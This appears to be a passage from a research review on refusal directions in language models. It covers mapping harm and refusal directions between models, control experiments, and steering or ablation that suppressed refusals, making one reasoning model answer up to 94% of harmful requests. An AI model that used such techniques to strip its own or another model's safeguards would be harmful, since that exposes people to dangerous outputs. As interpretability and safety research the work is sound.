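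A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the models share something. Bosco and Srinivasan used only 4 to 64 labelled prompts in the target model, Falcon-Mamba. They computed one direction from those prompts directly, and used the same prompts to fit a map that transferred a direction computed from plentiful data in Llama. They then tested both directions as detectors on a category absent from the data used to build them. With the threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the mapped direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the locally computed one 62.8%. Both detectors relied on the same target prompts, so those prompts alone cannot explain the gain, and some of the information about harm in Llama's direction evidently carries over. The experiment tested detection of harm, not control of refusal, and the mapped direction's advantage disappeared on categories that were in the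 data.

### Controls for specific content

In *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter control to test whether a mapped vector carries specific content. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions about stories and moral choices and did not test refusal.

For each question, they subtract a source model's activations for the incorrect answer from those for the correct answer, map the resulting vector into another model, and measure how much it raises the log-odds of the correct answer. A vector that carried only "the answer is B" would help on every question whose answer is B, so they compare each question's vector with one from a different question that has the same correct answer, scaled to the same length.

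| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| No vector | The intervention has an effect |
| Random vector of the same length | The effect depends on the direction |
| Vector from another question with the same answer | The effect depends on content specific to the question |

Different controls can support different conclusions. In a group of Qwen-based models, a general vector for the correct answer raised the log-odds by 1.98 on the moral questions, but the vector from the actual question did no better than one from a similar question with the same answer (difference −0.01, confidence interval −0.45 to 0.40). In a group of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the vector from the actual question did better than the one from the similar question by 1.91, with accuracy of 93.5% instead of 84.9%. An experiment with only the first two controls would have missed this contrast.

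Mapped vectors also need rescaling for the receiving model. The typical difference between two answers had a length of about 8,233 in Gemma-3-12B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Researchers want a refusal direction that works on every harmful request, so it doesn't need to carry content specific to any one request. A useful control would apply the same map to another meaningful direction from the source model, such as one for role-play or for crime as a topic. If the map preserves what is specific to each direction, ablating this mapped direction should affect refusal much less than ablating the mapped refusal direction.

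Bosco and Srinivasan used a weaker random control. Their flexible map can push even random vectors towards the target's refusal direction, so they removed that component from the random vectors after mapping. This stops the map's flexibility from inflating the control's effect, but a vector with no refusal component would have little effect wherever it came from. Before they removed the component, the random control had made the transfer from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral look non-specific.

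They also fitted maps to mismatched prompts, which lowered the cosine between the mapped and native directions from 0.95 to 0.17. This drop is expected if the mismatching paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, because that would destroy the class averages the map depends on. Shuffling prompts only within each class would keep the averages and test whether the map depends on anything else.

### Comparing refusal profiles over shared concepts

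Researchers can also compare two models without mapping one into the other, by describing each refusal direction in terms of concepts that both models represent. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) computed directions for 20 concepts in each model by contrasting prompts about the concept with neutral ones. Projecting the refusal direction onto these directions gives a profile of 20 numbers, whatever the model's width. The profiles of Qwen3-VL-2B and Ministral-3-14B had a correlation of 0.865, with high values for deception, safety warnings and legal language.

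With 20 concepts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.69 to 0.95, even if the concepts are independent. Some of the agreement could also come from the prompts, since requests that involve deception will produce a deception component in any model that represents deception. The correlation shows that the two directions have similar content, but not that the models use that content in the same way to refuse.

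### Steering a model that reasons first

Reasoning models are a harder test of whether the method transfers. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, steering reversed only 39% of refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but that figure comes from an unusual condition. The researchers first let the model reason and refuse without intervention. They then kept that reasoning in place and steered the model only while it wrote a new final answer. Other conditions gave very different results on the same 100 harmful requests:

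| Steering vector taken from | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of the request | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| End of the reasoning | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| End of the request | None | 70% |
| End of the request | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The 94% condition is closest to the usual experiment on chat models, where the model generates everything under the intervention, so by that standard the method transfers to this model. The 39% result shows instead that text the model has already written can keep it refusing after researchers change its activations.

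Steering and reasoning also reinforce each other. Steering worked on 39% of requests with the original reasoning, and the compliant reasoning worked on 48% without steering. If the two acted independently, together they would work on about $1 - 0.61 \times 0.52 = 68\%$ of requests, but they worked on 94%. This gap would be expected if the model adds up evidence from both sources and refuses when the total exceeds a threshold.

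The 70% is less informative because the table omits the unsteered model without reasoning. Some of the increase over 39% could therefore come from forcing the model to skip its usual reasoning. The steered rates are also slightly too high because they are the best across layers. The judge, a Llama Guard model, classified 86% of 50 hand-labelled replies correctly, compared with 68% for a list of refusal phrases.

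### Where reasoning models settle on refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning at which the outcome becomes fixed. They split a chain of thought into sentences and restarted the model from the prompt alone, then from the prompt plus the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. They sampled ten continuations from each starting point and scored the final replies for compliance. Once all ten continuations have the same outcome, that outcome is effectively fixed.

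In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcomes usually converged within the first few sentences, and often after the first one. In GPT-OSS-20B, they converged gradually over the whole chain of thought. The experiment used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes, so it shows when the outcome is settled in borderline cases but not how either model handles requests that it always refuses.

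The difference may come from training. DeepSeek's developers trained the smaller model to imitate a larger model's reasoning, with no documented safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies and rewarded it for the results. A model that only imitates deliberation might learn which endings tend to follow which openings. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, so comparing them cannot confirm that training explains the difference.

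The opening sentences had similar effects in another model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave sentences from the Llama-based model to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an opening that almost always led to compliance in the first model had an average compliance score of 1.00 in the second, and one that always led to refusal had a score of 0.13. Unlike a vector, a sentence can be used in another model without mapping between the models' activations. The effects may have been similar because both models learned from the same teacher.

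Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated refusal directions in four reasoning models, during both reasoning and reply. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on benign reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, far more than the average loss in the 13 chat models. Their result for GPT-OSS-20B conflicts with that of Reblitz-Richardson, who found no direction whose ablation produced many coherent answers from that model. The two studies estimated the direction differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted prompts by the outcome of many sampled replies, and this method may matter more in a model whose refusals depend on what it writes while reasoning.
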